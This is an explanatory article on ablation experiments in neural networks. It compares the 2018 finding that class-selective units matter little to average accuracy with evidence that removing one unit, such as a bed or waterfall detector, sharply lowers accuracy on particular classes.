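# Why removing one unit can erase a class or an object when selective units matter little to a network's accuracy

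## Removing a unit from a network and measuring what is lost

An artificial neural network turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as the label "bedroom" by passing numbers through layers of small elements called units. Researchers can study what one unit contributes by switching it off and measuring what the network then gets wrong. Their results seem to conflict. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that units tied closely to one class mattered no more to the performance of image classifiers than other units did. But when Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) switched off a single unit that responds to beds, in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, their network's accuracy on bedrooms fell by 15 points.

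### What a unit is

In a fully connected layer, each unit multiplies every output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function, usually one that turns negative sums into zero. The resulting number is the unit's activation. Training adjusts the weights and biases to make the network's answers match the labels on its training examples. Nobody chooses what each unit responds to, so researchers have to find out after training.

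Networks that process images mostly use convolutional layers. Each unit in a convolutional layer has weights for only a small patch, and the layer applies the same weights at every position in the image. The unit's output is a grid of numbers, called a feature map or channel, with high values wherever the pattern in the weights occurs. VGG-16, the scene classifier studied in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), has 512 units in its last convolutional layer, and each outputs a 14 by 14 grid. Switching off one unit removes all 196 of its numbers. Morcos and colleagues use "unit" both for the single number in a fully connected layer and for the whole map in a convolutional one, and the later experiments on image networks do the same.

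### Two meanings of "selective"

A unit can be selective for a class, meaning one of the labels the network has to give. To measure this, Morcos and colleagues adapted an index from neuroscience. They average the unit's activation over all the test images of each class (in a convolutional layer they first average over the positions in the map), take the class with the highest average, and compare it with the average over all the other classes:

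$$\text{class selectivity index} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Here $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's highest class-average activation and $\mu_{-max}$ is its mean activation across the remaining classes. Because these units' activations are never negative, the index ranges from 0 to 1. It is 0 for a unit with the same average on every class and 1 for a unit that is active on only one class.

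In a hypothetical network with ten classes, one unit averages 6 on cats and 0 on every other class, so its index is (6 − 0) / (6 + 0) = 1. Another unit averages 6 on each of five animal classes and 0 on each of five vehicle classes. Its highest class average is also 6, but the other nine classes average (4 × 6 + 5 × 0) / 9, or about 2.67, so its index is (6 − 2.67) / (6 + 2.67), or about 0.38.

The animal unit can be more informative than the cat unit despite its low score. If both units respond without error and the classes are equally common, the animal unit provides one bit of information because it halves the possibilities. The cat unit provides slightly under half a bit on average, because nine times out of ten it only rules out cats. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that a unit with a little information about every class would get a low index, and they found similar results when they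 repeated their analyses with a measure of information instead. The index also doesn't reflect the size of a unit's responses. A unit that averages 0.006 on cats and 0 elsewhere still scores 1, and the formula doesn't include how heavily the next layer weighs the unit's output.

An index based on averages can also mislead. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) describes a unit in AlexNet, an early image classifier, that scored 0.94 on an index of this kind although only 11 of the 100 images that activated it most belonged to its supposed class. With hundreds of classes, a few strong responses scattered among the other classes can fill the top hundred without raising those classes' average by much. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) uses the name "class selectivity index" for a different quantity, calculated from the labels of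 the images that activate a unit most. The ablation experiments on image classifiers use the formula above.

A unit can also be selective for a visual concept that the network was never trained to name. A network that learns to label scenes gets no label for "lamp", but one of its units may still respond wherever a lamp appears. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, measure this with a score called intersection over union, or IoU, which serves here as the concept match. They start from a large set of images with every lamp, door, patch of grass and so on outlined. For each unit, they find the level that its activation exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all positions, enlarge its activation map to image size, and mark the regions above that level. To score the unit for lamps, they add up the area where the marked regions and lamps overlap across all the images, then divide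 it by the total area that either covers. If the marked regions cover 40 squares, lamps cover 60, and 20 squares belong to both, the concept match is 20 / (40 + 60 − 20) = 0.25.

Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector for a concept when the match exceeds 0.04. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because the unit's marked regions cover only about 0.5 percent of the total area by design. If a concept covers 5 percent, even a unit whose marked regions all fall inside it cannot score much above 0.1. A unit with a modest score can still detect its concept well. In the 2020 work on VGG-16, a unit with a match of 0.09 for airplanes distinguished airplane photographs from those of other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 percent, on images that the network had not trained on. That later work sets the level for marking regions at the top 1 percent and takes its outlines from a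 second network instead of human annotators, so scores from the two papers are not strictly comparable. The method also cannot find a concept that is missing from its list, and a unit that responds perfectly to such a concept will score badly on the listed ones.

A unit can match a concept well without being selective for a class. For example, a unit that responds to sky may match "sky" very well but have a low class selectivity index, because sky appears in images of beaches, airfields and ski slopes. Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity only for classes and leave open whether their finding applies to units selective for features.

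### Switching a unit off

Ablating a unit means holding its output at a fixed value for every input while leaving the rest of the network unchanged. The method comes from neuroscience, and Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) describe it in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* as silencing neurons. Silencing a single neuron in a living brain is difficult, but in an artificial network a researcher can silence any unit exactly and record every effect.

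Researchers do not retrain the network after the ablation. In pruning, by contrast, engineers remove units to make a network smaller and may retrain the rest to recover lost accuracy. Retraining after an ablation would let other units take over the removed unit's function, so the experiment would measure what the network can learn to do without the unit instead of what it loses when the unit is removed.

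The simplest replacement for a unit's activation is zero. Zhou and colleagues set the unit's weights and bias to zero, so that it contributes nothing for any image. The usual alternative is the unit's mean activation over a set of inputs. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) argues that the mean is the best general estimate if later parts of the network have no information about the unit's value on a particular input, whereas zero may be so unusual that it acts as a strong signal of its own.

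For the image classifiers in this debate, the evidence favors zero over the mean. Morcos and colleagues tried both values on convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Setting units to their mean did significantly more damage than setting them to zero, and they used zero from then on. This is likely because many of these units output zero on most images, so they rarely take their mean value.

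Researchers who study transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, tend to consider replacing a component's output with zero more disruptive than replacing it with its mean. Each component adds its output to a running total that later components read. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing a component irrelevant to the task can therefore push later, relevant components outside their normal range, and that using the mean is less likely to do so.

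How much the choice of replacement value matters depends on the experiment. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes searching for the constant that increases the network's loss least, and proves that zero, the mean or a value from another input cannot give a smaller loss. Measured against that constant, these ordinary methods can only overstate a component's importance. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), keeping a selected part of a transformer and replacing everything else preserved the model's prediction in 33 percent of cases with zeros and in 3 percent with values from other inputs. But when Li and Subramani repeated their zero ablations of language models with the mean in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), they reached the same conclusions.

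### Needing a unit, and the unit being enough

Ablation removes a unit from a trained network to test whether the network needs it. If the network can no longer recognise bedrooms, it needed the unit for that task, at least for the images tested. Researchers can also do the opposite and hold a unit's output at a high value, which tests whether the unit is enough to produce the behaviour it seems linked to.

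Removing a unit can change the network's output when forcing it on does not, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose two units both respond to beds, and the next layer needs a signal from only one of them to give the label "bedroom". Removing either unit changes nothing, because the other still carries the information, but forcing either on may be enough to produce the label. If instead the next layer gives the label only when a bed unit and an indoor unit are both active, the network never gives the label without the bed unit, but forcing that unit on in a picture of a beach doesn't produce it.

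In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) applied both tests to networks that generate images. They treat a set of units as the cause of an object, such as trees, if forcing the units on makes trees appear and forcing them to zero makes trees disappear. A high concept match would not establish this, because a unit's activity can rise and fall with the trees in a picture without producing them.

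*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes ablation as evidence of necessity only for the inputs tested, and forcing a feature on as evidence of sufficiency only in a particular context. Either intervention can also put the network into a state that no real input would produce, which is a reason to test many inputs and compare with controls. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that an ablation supports a claim about its effect on a chosen measure for the inputs tried, but does not by itself show that the researchers have found the only place where the network does the job.

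Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity considered harmful* that ablation only shows the effect of removing a unit from a network that had it throughout training. Neither test can show whether the network had to develop such a unit in the first place, because answering that requires changing the training.

### Three choices that differ between experiments

The experiments behind the two findings differ in how many units researchers remove, how they choose them, and what they measure afterwards.

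Some experiments remove units one at a time and others remove progressively larger sets. Leavitt and Morcos warn that when several units share information, ablating any one of them would show little effect and could lead to the wrong conclusion that the information is unimportant. Removing many units, on the other hand, may make a network worse whatever those units did. Li and Subramani therefore also remove a random set of the same size and mix of components, and count only the difference between the two effects.

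Researchers can choose which units to remove by a property, such as the class index or the concept match, to test whether that property predicts importance. Or they can remove every unit in turn, rank the units by the loss on one class, and then remove the top-ranked units together. This second method tests whether a few important units exist, and a large effect is much less surprising because the units were chosen for the damage they cause. A network may have a handful of crucial units that its selectivity scores don't identify. Morcos and colleagues write in an appendix that some units may well matter more than others, and predictably so, but that class selectivity is a poor way to tell which.

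Overall accuracy is the share of all test images that the network labels correctly. With equal numbers of images per class, it equals the average of the class accuracies, so in a network with 100 classes, one class could fall from 80 percent to zero and overall accuracy would drop by only 0.8 points. Zhou and colleagues therefore also record how much accuracy drops on each class (the class accuracy drop) and summarize a unit's importance by the largest of these drops. They count an image as correct only if the network picks the right label out of all of them, whereas Bau and colleagues, in the 2020 work, test only whether the network can tell the class from everything else, so guessing scores 50 percent. A network that generates images assigns no labels, so the researchers measure its images instead. They use a separate network to mark the trees in each picture and compare how much of the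 picture the trees cover before and after removal.

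## The 2018 finding that selective units matter no more than others to average performance

Morcos and colleagues first asked why some networks do well on images they have never seen while others only memorize their training examples. They suspected that networks that memorize rely more on individual units, and they designed their ablation experiments to test this. They compared selective and unselective units last.

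The experiments used three image classifiers, all small by today's standards. The simplest was a fully connected network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in ten classes. It had two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output), with 128 units each in the selectivity experiment. The next was an 11-layer convolutional network with 2,816 feature maps, trained on CIFAR-10. The largest was ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

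### Removing units in growing numbers

Morcos and colleagues forced some networks to memorize by shuffling a fraction of the training labels, so that a picture of a frog might be labeled "truck". A network can only learn such a label by memorizing the picture. They then set randomly chosen units to zero in growing numbers and plotted accuracy against the share of units removed. The resulting cumulative ablation curve starts near 100 percent, because the networks had learned their training images almost perfectly, and falls to the level of guessing once no units are left.

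Networks that had learned shuffled labels lost accuracy much sooner, as units were removed, than networks trained on true labels. Morcos and colleagues had expected this because a network that memorizes has to use more of its capacity, so a randomly chosen unit is more likely to matter. They measured accuracy on the training images, since no network can do well on new images after learning random labels. In the two convolutional networks, they removed maps only from the last three layers.

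The pattern also appeared without shuffled labels. In a set of 200 networks that were trained on the ordinary CIFAR-10 images and differed only in starting weights, training data order and learning rate, the five most accurate on new images withstood the removal of units better than the five least accurate. In another set of 192 networks, the area under the ablation curve had a correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images.

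Dropout, a training method that switches off random units at each step, gave only limited protection when units were removed after training. Networks trained with 10, 20 or 30 percent of their units switched off kept their accuracy until about that share was removed. Beyond that point, the networks that had learned random labels got worse much faster than those that had learned true labels. Morcos and colleagues suggest that a network can withstand dropout by copying information into just enough units.

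All these curves come from removing units in random order, so they show how much a network relies on its units in general, not which units it relies on. But they gave Morcos and colleagues a reason to doubt that selective units are important. If the networks that generalize best depend little on any single unit, the cat detectors and similar units that researchers had singled out for study might not contribute much to performance.

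### Selectivity and the damage from removal

Morcos and colleagues ran this test on networks trained on true labels. They calculated the class selectivity index of every unit, set the units to zero one at a time, and recorded how much the loss on the test images rose. The loss is the quantity that training reduces, and in a classifier it is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability.

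Loss is a finer measure than accuracy because it can rise while the network's top answer stays the same. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) describes such cases in language models with about a billion parameters, where removing a group of components shrank the correct answer's lead over other answers but left it in first place. Morcos and colleagues measured loss, so they would have detected such an effect. But they averaged the loss over the test images of all classes and did not report the damage for each class.

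They compared selectivity and damage with Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the units by each quantity and measures how well the two rankings agree. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. On MNIST the correlation was 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective units had almost no effect. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing the more selective maps tended to do less damage. The square of −0.428 is about 0.18, so selectivity accounts for roughly 18 percent of the variation in the damage ranking. On ImageNet, removing highly selective maps was no more harmful than removing unselective ones.

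The CIFAR-10 figure pools all the layers, which makes it harder to interpret. In all three networks, removing units from early layers did more damage than removing units from late ones, and in both convolutional networks selectivity increased with depth. Those two trends alone would produce a negative correlation across the whole network, even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. Morcos and colleagues therefore also calculated the correlation for each layer separately. Early layers accounted for most of the negative relationship, and later layers showed no relationship.

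The result for early layers is not very surprising. Units there tend to respond to simple patterns such as edges and textures, which appear in pictures of every class, so these units have a low selectivity index, and much of the later processing depends on them. The lack of any relationship in later layers is more surprising, because selective units are most common there.

Engineers who prune networks often choose which units to remove by summing the absolute values of each unit's weights. Barrett and colleagues describe this sum as one of the best signals of a feature map's importance. Morcos and colleagues found that it had no correlation with the selectivity index on ImageNet and a negative correlation on CIFAR-10.

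### Why a unit tied to many classes can matter more

The finding is partly a result of how selectivity and damage were measured. Zeroing a unit whose selectivity index is 1 changes nothing for images outside its preferred class, so it can raise the average loss only through that class, which makes up a tenth of the images in CIFAR-10 and a thousandth in ImageNet.

The previous section described two hypothetical units, one that responds only to cats and one that responds to five animal classes out of ten. If removing the cat unit raises the loss on cat images by 0.5, the average loss over ten equally common classes rises by 0.05. If removing the animal unit raises the loss on each of its five classes by 0.2, the average rises by 0.1. The animal unit is therefore twice as important to the average loss, although removing it raises the loss on any single class by less than removing the cat unit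 does on cats. In a network with 1,000 equally common classes, the same 0.5 increase on cat images would raise the average by only 0.0005.

The animal unit scores only 0.38 because the other animal classes raise the average that its highest class is compared with. In general, if a unit responds equally to $k$ out of $n$ classes and not at all to the others, the formula reduces to

$$\text{class selectivity index} = \frac{n-k}{n+k-2}$$

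The table below applies this to some idealized units. The information column assumes equally common classes and a unit that responds without error.

| Classes in the task | Classes the unit responds to | Selectivity index | Information about the class (bits) | Share of images that removal can affect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 10% |
| 10 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 20% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 50% |
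| 1,000 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 50% |

The index therefore depends heavily on the number of classes. With ten classes, a unit that responds to half of them looks unselective. With 1,000 classes, a unit that responds to 100 breeds of dog still scores 0.82, and one that responds to five classes scores 0.99. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* found that 1,487 of the 2,239 units examined in one fully connected layer of AlexNet, which also has 1,000 classes, scored above 0.9. When most units score that high, the index can't do much to separate important units from unimportant ones. ResNet-50's scores may be more spread out, but the same arithmetic applies.

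The replacement value may also affect the comparison. Morcos and colleagues used only zero when they measured the damage from single units. They tested the mean only in cumulative ablations, where it did more harm than zero. If the cat unit averages 6 on cats and 0 elsewhere, its mean over ten classes is 0.6. Replacing its output with the mean would send the next layer a weak cat signal for every truck and ship, so ablating a highly selective unit could affect all the images instead of a tenth of them. Whether this would change the correlations is an open question. The choice does not always matter, since *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compared zero, the mean and the value from a contrasting input in a language model with 32 billion parameters and found the same overall pattern with all three.

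The index's low scores for units like the animal unit can't fully explain why it predicts the damage poorly. Morcos and colleagues also tried mutual information, which gives such units higher scores because it measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class. It was generally a poor predictor too, although the results were somewhat less consistent than with the index, and in CIFAR-10 there seemed to be some relationship in the very early and very late layers.

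One candidate is the size of a unit's response, which neither measure accounts for. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) studied four ImageNet classifiers (AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101) in *Much Easier Said Than Done*. For one class at a time, they divided each layer's units into 16 equal groups by how much more the units responded to that class than to others and by how active they were overall. They then set a whole group to zero and counted how many places the correct label fell in the network's ranking of labels.

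In all four networks, removing the group of units that was both most selective and most active did the most damage. In one layer of AlexNet, it lowered the rank of the label "bookcase" by nearly 300 places. Removing other highly selective groups often had little effect. Hayne and colleagues suggest that ablations based on selectivity alone mix these strong and weak effects, which would explain why the relationship between selectivity and importance looks weak. But their experiment measures damage to the class that a group is selective for, so it doesn't show that strongly active selective units matter more to average performance.

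Another candidate is duplicated information, which can hide the importance of even a highly selective unit.

### Batch normalization lowers selectivity

Batch normalization rescales each unit's input so that its average and spread are similar in every batch of training images. It was introduced to make training faster and more stable. Morcos and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with and without it, and the networks with it kept their accuracy much longer as units were removed.

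Without batch normalization, a large share of the feature maps were highly selective for a class. Batch normalization substantially reduced this selectivity but increased the mutual information between each map and the class. Selectivity can fall while mutual information rises, as the table shows. When a unit in a ten-class network goes from responding to one class to responding to five, its selectivity index falls from 1 to 0.38 while its information about the class roughly doubles.

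Zhou and colleagues found something similar when they added batch normalization to the five convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, but removing a single unit lowered accuracy less on the class that depended on it most.

The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks in the selectivity test used batch normalization, so their correlations were measured after a kind of training that had already made highly selective units less common. The MNIST network was not convolutional, and its correlation was close to zero.

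### What the authors claimed and what they had not measured

The finding is fairly narrow. In three image classifiers, a unit's class selectivity poorly predicted how much the average loss rose when the unit was set to zero. Morcos and colleagues cautiously suggested two broader implications.

They suggested that highly selective units may harm a network's performance, but the evidence for this is indirect. Removing a harmful unit should improve the network, whereas the negative correlation on CIFAR-10 shows only that removing selective units tended to do less damage. Batch normalization lowers selectivity and improves performance, but it also changes many other things about training, so the improvement could come from one of those. Testing the claim properly requires changing the units' selectivity during training, which Leavitt and Morcos later did.

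They also warned that methods for understanding networks through their most selective units "may be misleading", such as activation maximization, in which researchers search for the input that makes a unit respond most strongly. The worry is reasonable, because a researcher who studies only the units that are easy to describe may learn little about how the network reaches most of its answers. But this does not mean that the description of any particular unit is wrong, or that the unit has no function.

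Morcos and colleagues limited their claims to class selectivity and left open the question of selectivity for features. Two of them, Morcos and Barrett (2018), made a broader claim in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, a summary they wrote for DeepMind, where they worked. They reported that "cat neurons" were no more important than "confusing" neurons with no obvious preference, and described this as a finding about interpretable neurons in general.

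That wording leaves out units that are easy to interpret but not tied to one class, like the sky unit described earlier. They would count as less selective in the experiment, so some of the damage from removing "confusing" neurons may have come from removing units with a clear function.

### Later tests of the finding

The result for average performance also holds in other image classifiers. When Zhou and colleagues removed single units from three convolutional layers of AlexNet, overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point whichever unit they chose, and removing more selective units tended to reduce it less. Accuracy on individual classes could fall far more.

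*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) lists two further replications, by Amjad and colleagues in 2018 and Kanda and colleagues in 2020, although Amjad's group also found that selectivity could be beneficial when they removed units in groups. Ranadive's group, which included Morcos, trained ten ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. In the early and middle parts of the network, removing the most selective channels first did less harm than removing channels at random. In the last part, where the 2018 experiments had found no relationship, it did more harm.

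No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the original test, which compares class selectivity with the change in average loss, on a current image classifier such as a vision transformer. Recent work that cites the finding mostly tests other questions. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026), for instance, ranks individual weights by size and measures how much of the network's accuracy each band of weights accounts for.

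The closest recent parallel comes from a vision transformer that reconstructs radar images. In *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, Singh and Krishna (2026) identified 36 neurons that respond selectively to speckle, the grainy noise typical of radar. They gave these neurons the values they would have had on a clean image, rather than removing them, and the reconstruction got slightly worse. Doing the same with 64 other neurons, chosen by their estimated effect on the reconstruction, recovered 44.1 percent of the quality lost to speckle, measured on images not used to choose the neurons. As in the 2018 finding, selectivity was a poor guide to which neurons mattered, but here the neurons were selective for a type of noise and the network does not classify anything.

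Selective units can look more important when the effect of removing them is measured on individual classes. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that switching off 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz in a general-purpose audio model harmed musical genre classification more than switching off randomly chosen neurons did.

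## One unit in a scene classifier and the accuracy it costs on bedrooms

Zhou and colleagues wrote their 2018 paper in reply to Morcos and colleagues. They argue that the two sets of results are compatible, because a selective unit can matter little to overall accuracy but a great deal to accuracy on a few classes.

They trained AlexNet and the 18-layer ResNet18 from scratch on two collections of photographs, once on ImageNet and once on Places. Places has 1.6 million training images in 365 scene classes, such as "bedroom" and "waterfall". They measured all accuracies on validation images, which the networks had not trained on.

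### The bed unit and the waterfall unit

Unit 115 in the last convolutional layer of the Places AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered the network's overall validation accuracy from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but lowered accuracy on "youth hostel" by 23 points and on "bedroom" by 15.

Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points and also lowered it on "fountain" and "hot spring". In the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, one unit responds to trade signs on a white background. Removing it lowered accuracy most on "ambulance", "tow truck" and "pop bottle", which have little in common except that they often carry lettering.

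Zhou and colleagues chose these units as illustrations, but large drops in class accuracy were common. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer of the Places network, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

### Why the average hardly moves

Because every class has the same number of validation images, the drop in overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracy drops:

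$$\text{overall drop} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} d_c$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes and $d_c$ is the drop on class $c$, which is negative if the class gains accuracy. If "waterfall" loses 50 points and no other class changes, overall accuracy falls by 50/365, or about 0.14 points.

By the same formula, the overall drop of 0.2 points from removing unit 115 means that the class drops add up to 0.2 × 365 = 73 points. "Youth hostel" and "bedroom" account for 38 of them, which leaves 35 points for the other 363 classes, or about 0.1 points each on average. These sums are rough because the published accuracies have only one decimal place. The true overall drop could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3 points, so the total could be anywhere from about 37 to 110 points.

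The total is also a net figure, so gains on some classes can hide losses on others. Suppose removing a unit lowers accuracy by 12 points on each of ten classes and raises it by one point on each of 47 others. The net loss is again 73 points (120 minus 47), and overall accuracy again falls by 0.2 points. Gains are possible because a unit can contribute to mistakes as well as to correct answers. For example, if the sofa in a living room activates the bed unit, the network may label the room "bedroom", and removing the unit may correct the label.

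Leavitt and Morcos cite such gains to explain why overall accuracy often stays the same in these experiments. But the gains Zhou and colleagues found were slight and occurred in a few classes with no clear connection to what the unit responds to. Averaging over 365 classes would keep the overall drop small even if no class gained anything.

Measuring the largest class drop instead of overall accuracy can reverse the ranking of narrow and broad units, such as the cat and animal units described earlier. Suppose removing a narrow unit lowers accuracy on one class by 40 points, while removing a broad unit lowers accuracy on each of 100 classes by 2 points. Overall accuracy falls by 0.11 points for the narrow unit and 0.55 for the broad one, so the broad unit looks five times as important. The narrow unit looks 20 times as important when judged by the largest class drop. The way these measures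 are calculated therefore favors selective units on the largest class drop and disfavors them on overall accuracy.

### Which properties go with the damage

Zhou and colleagues then compared the damage from each unit in the Places AlexNet with several of its properties. Besides the class selectivity index and the concept match, they used the sum of a unit's absolute weights (the weight norm) and the class correlation, which measures how closely the unit's activation rises and falls with the probability that the network gives to a class. Their paper plots accuracy drops as negative numbers, so the signs of its correlations run opposite to what a reader might expect. In words, the results were:

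| A unit with a higher ... | Effect of removal on overall accuracy | Largest class drop |
|---|---|---|
| class selectivity index | tends to be less harmful | tends to be larger (strong relationship) |
| class correlation | tends to be less harmful | tends to be larger (strong relationship) |
| concept match | tends to be less harmful | tends to be larger (weaker relationship) |
| weight norm | tends to be more harmful | tends to be larger |

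The overall accuracy column agrees with the 2018 finding, but the relationship with selectivity reverses for the largest class drop. Some of that reversal comes from the advantage that narrow units have on this measure. But a unit can respond to a single class and still have no effect on the network's accuracy on that class, if the next layer gives its output little weight or other units carry the same information.

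Zhou and colleagues suggest that the concept match is less closely related to the largest class drop because units that match a concept contribute to many classes. A bed detector, for example, is useful for bedrooms, hotel rooms and youth hostels. The weight norm is the only one of the four properties associated with greater damage on both measures, which may be why engineers have used it successfully to prune networks. Larger weights usually produce larger outputs, so this also fits Hayne and colleagues' finding that selective units do the most damage when they are strongly active.

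These correlations pool all the units that Zhou and colleagues tested in the network, across several layers. Selectivity tends to rise with depth, so differences between layers may explain some of the relationship, as they did for the CIFAR-10 figure in the earlier experiments.

### How large a drop chance would produce

The largest class drop is the biggest of 365 noisy numbers, so it is usually large even when no class depends on the unit. The noise comes from the limited number of validation images in each class. Suppose removing a unit turns 2 percent of the network's answers from right to wrong and another 2 percent from wrong to right, whatever the class. Overall accuracy does not change. But if each class has 100 images, only about four answers per class change, and in some classes nearly all of those changes will be from right to wrong by chance.

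The standard deviation of a class's drop is then roughly the square root of the share of answers that change, divided by the number of images:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04}{100}} = 0.02 \text{, or 2 points}$$

The largest of 365 such class drops is typically about three standard deviations above zero, so chance alone would produce a largest drop of about 6 points.

It is not entirely clear how many images per class Zhou and colleagues used. They give 200 for Places, but Bau and colleagues report 36,500 validation images for the same 365 classes, or 100 per class. The accuracy drops that Zhou and colleagues report for single classes are all whole percentage points, as they would be with 100 images, but rounding could also explain that. The table shows how the result depends on the number of images, with 4 percent of answers changing in each case.

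| Collection | Classes | Images per class | Largest class drop expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places, as Zhou and colleagues state | 365 | 200 | about 4 points |
| Places, as Bau and colleagues state | 365 | 100 | about 6 points |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 50 | about 10 points |

Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the losses of 15, 23 and 50 points on Places. It is less certain that removing any one of more than half the units lowers some class's accuracy by over 10 points. For chance to produce a largest drop of 10 points on Places, removing a unit would have to change about 11 percent of the answers with 100 images per class, or about 23 percent with 200. That seems a lot for one unit in a layer of 256, but Zhou and colleagues do not give the actual share. On ImageNet, 4 percent would be enough. Researchers could avoid this problem by using half the images to find the class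 that loses the most accuracy when a unit is removed, and the other half to measure the drop.

### Random directions as a baseline

Zhou and colleagues compared units with random directions. At each position in the image, a layer outputs a list of numbers, one per unit. A random rotation turns this list into an equally long list of new numbers, each a mixture of all the original ones. Zhou and colleagues set one of the mixtures to zero, reversed the rotation and passed the result to the next layer. Without the zeroing, the rotation and its reversal cancel out and accuracy stays the same.

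A hypothetical layer with two units shows how removing one unit differs from removing a mixture of units. One unit responds to beds and the other to waterfalls, so their outputs are (6, 0) on a bedroom and (0, 6) on a waterfall. Setting the bed unit to zero changes the bedroom's outputs to (0, 0) and doesn't affect the waterfall's. Rotating the original outputs by 45 degrees gives two mixtures of the units, with values (4.2, −4.2) for the bedroom and (4.2, 4.2) for the waterfall. Setting the first mixture to zero and reversing the rotation gives (3, −3) for the bedroom and (−3, 3) for the waterfall. Both procedures remove the same total activity, measured by the sum of squares, but removing the bed unit takes all of it from the bedroom, while removing the mixture takes half from each image.

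The random-direction baseline controls for noise in the largest class drop, because both measurements take the largest drop across the same 365 classes on the same images. It also controls for the possibility that removing any one direction from the layer would sharply reduce accuracy on some class. Zhou and colleagues ran the comparison on the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and the last group of layers in ResNet18. In both, removing a unit tended to cause a larger maximum class drop than removing a random direction. Removing a unit also reduced overall accuracy more, but the difference was very small.

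If removing a random direction changes fewer answers than removing a unit, it also produces less noise, so part of the gap between the two could remain even if no unit were specialized. The control also compares units with random directions as groups, so it cannot show that any particular unit's largest drop is real.

Other evidence suggests that individual units are special directions. In *Interpretable Representation Learning for Visual Intelligence*, Zhou (2018) found that randomly rotating a layer of AlexNet substantially reduced how well its directions matched visual concepts. For most concepts, the best single unit was a better match than the best mixture from the rotated layer.

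### Predicting which class will suffer

If noise alone determined which class lost the most accuracy when a unit was removed, the unit's properties would not help predict that class. Zhou and colleagues tested this by training five copies of the Places AlexNet from different starting weights. Using the units in the last convolutional layer of three copies, they fitted a simple statistical model that predicts the most damaged class from a unit's properties. They then applied the model to the units of the other two copies.

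The model named the right class for 38.7 percent of the units when its input was the concept match against each of 1,198 concepts. It was right for 38.3 percent with class correlation as input, 38.1 percent with class selectivity, and 39.1 percent when the predictions from all three were averaged. A random guess among 365 classes would be right about 0.3 percent of the time. A fairer baseline would always name the class that units damage most often, but Zhou and colleagues do not report one. Even so, noise seems unlikely to produce this much agreement between separately trained networks.

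This is better evidence than the bed and waterfall examples that the damage is specific, because it covers every unit in the layer. It also means the model was wrong about more than 60 percent of the units, though some of the errors are probably noise. If a unit matters about equally to hotel rooms and bedrooms, a handful of images will determine which has the larger drop.

Other errors may arise because, as Leavitt and Morcos note, the class that activates a unit most is not always the class whose accuracy depends on it most. The selectivity index depends on how strongly a unit responds to each class, whereas the drop in accuracy also depends on what other evidence the network has for that class. For example, ambulances may activate a lettering unit less than shop fronts do, but the network may lose more accuracy on ambulances without that unit if it has few other ways to tell them from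 vans. So a large drop in accuracy on a class does not confirm that the unit is a detector for that class.

### Several units at a time, and the effect of dropout

Zhou and colleagues also removed units one at a time from the last convolutional layer of the Places AlexNet, running a separate sequence for each class. At each step, they removed the unit whose loss hurt accuracy on that class most, given the units already gone. This is called greedy removal because it chooses each unit without planning ahead.

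Removing five units lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 percentage points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. The average class started at about 50 percent, so removing ten units left it at around 10 percent or below. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units made almost no difference to a class's accuracy.

The random sequence is an imperfect control because the greedy method searches hundreds of units at every step and can benefit from noise, while a random sequence cannot. In the hypothetical case above, where each unit changes 4 percent of the answers regardless of class, picking the most damaging of 256 units on 100 images would lower a class's accuracy by about 6 points in the first step. Repeating the search could lower it by more than 20 points after five steps, even though no unit had any particular connection to that class. Zhou and colleagues mention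 only one set of validation images, so they appear to have chosen the units and measured the damage on the same images.

The effect is unlikely to be mostly noise, however. When Bau and colleagues later ranked units on training images and measured the damage on separate validation images, removing a small set of units still eliminated most of a network's ability to recognize a class. The figures of 28 and 40 points are probably somewhat too high for new images.

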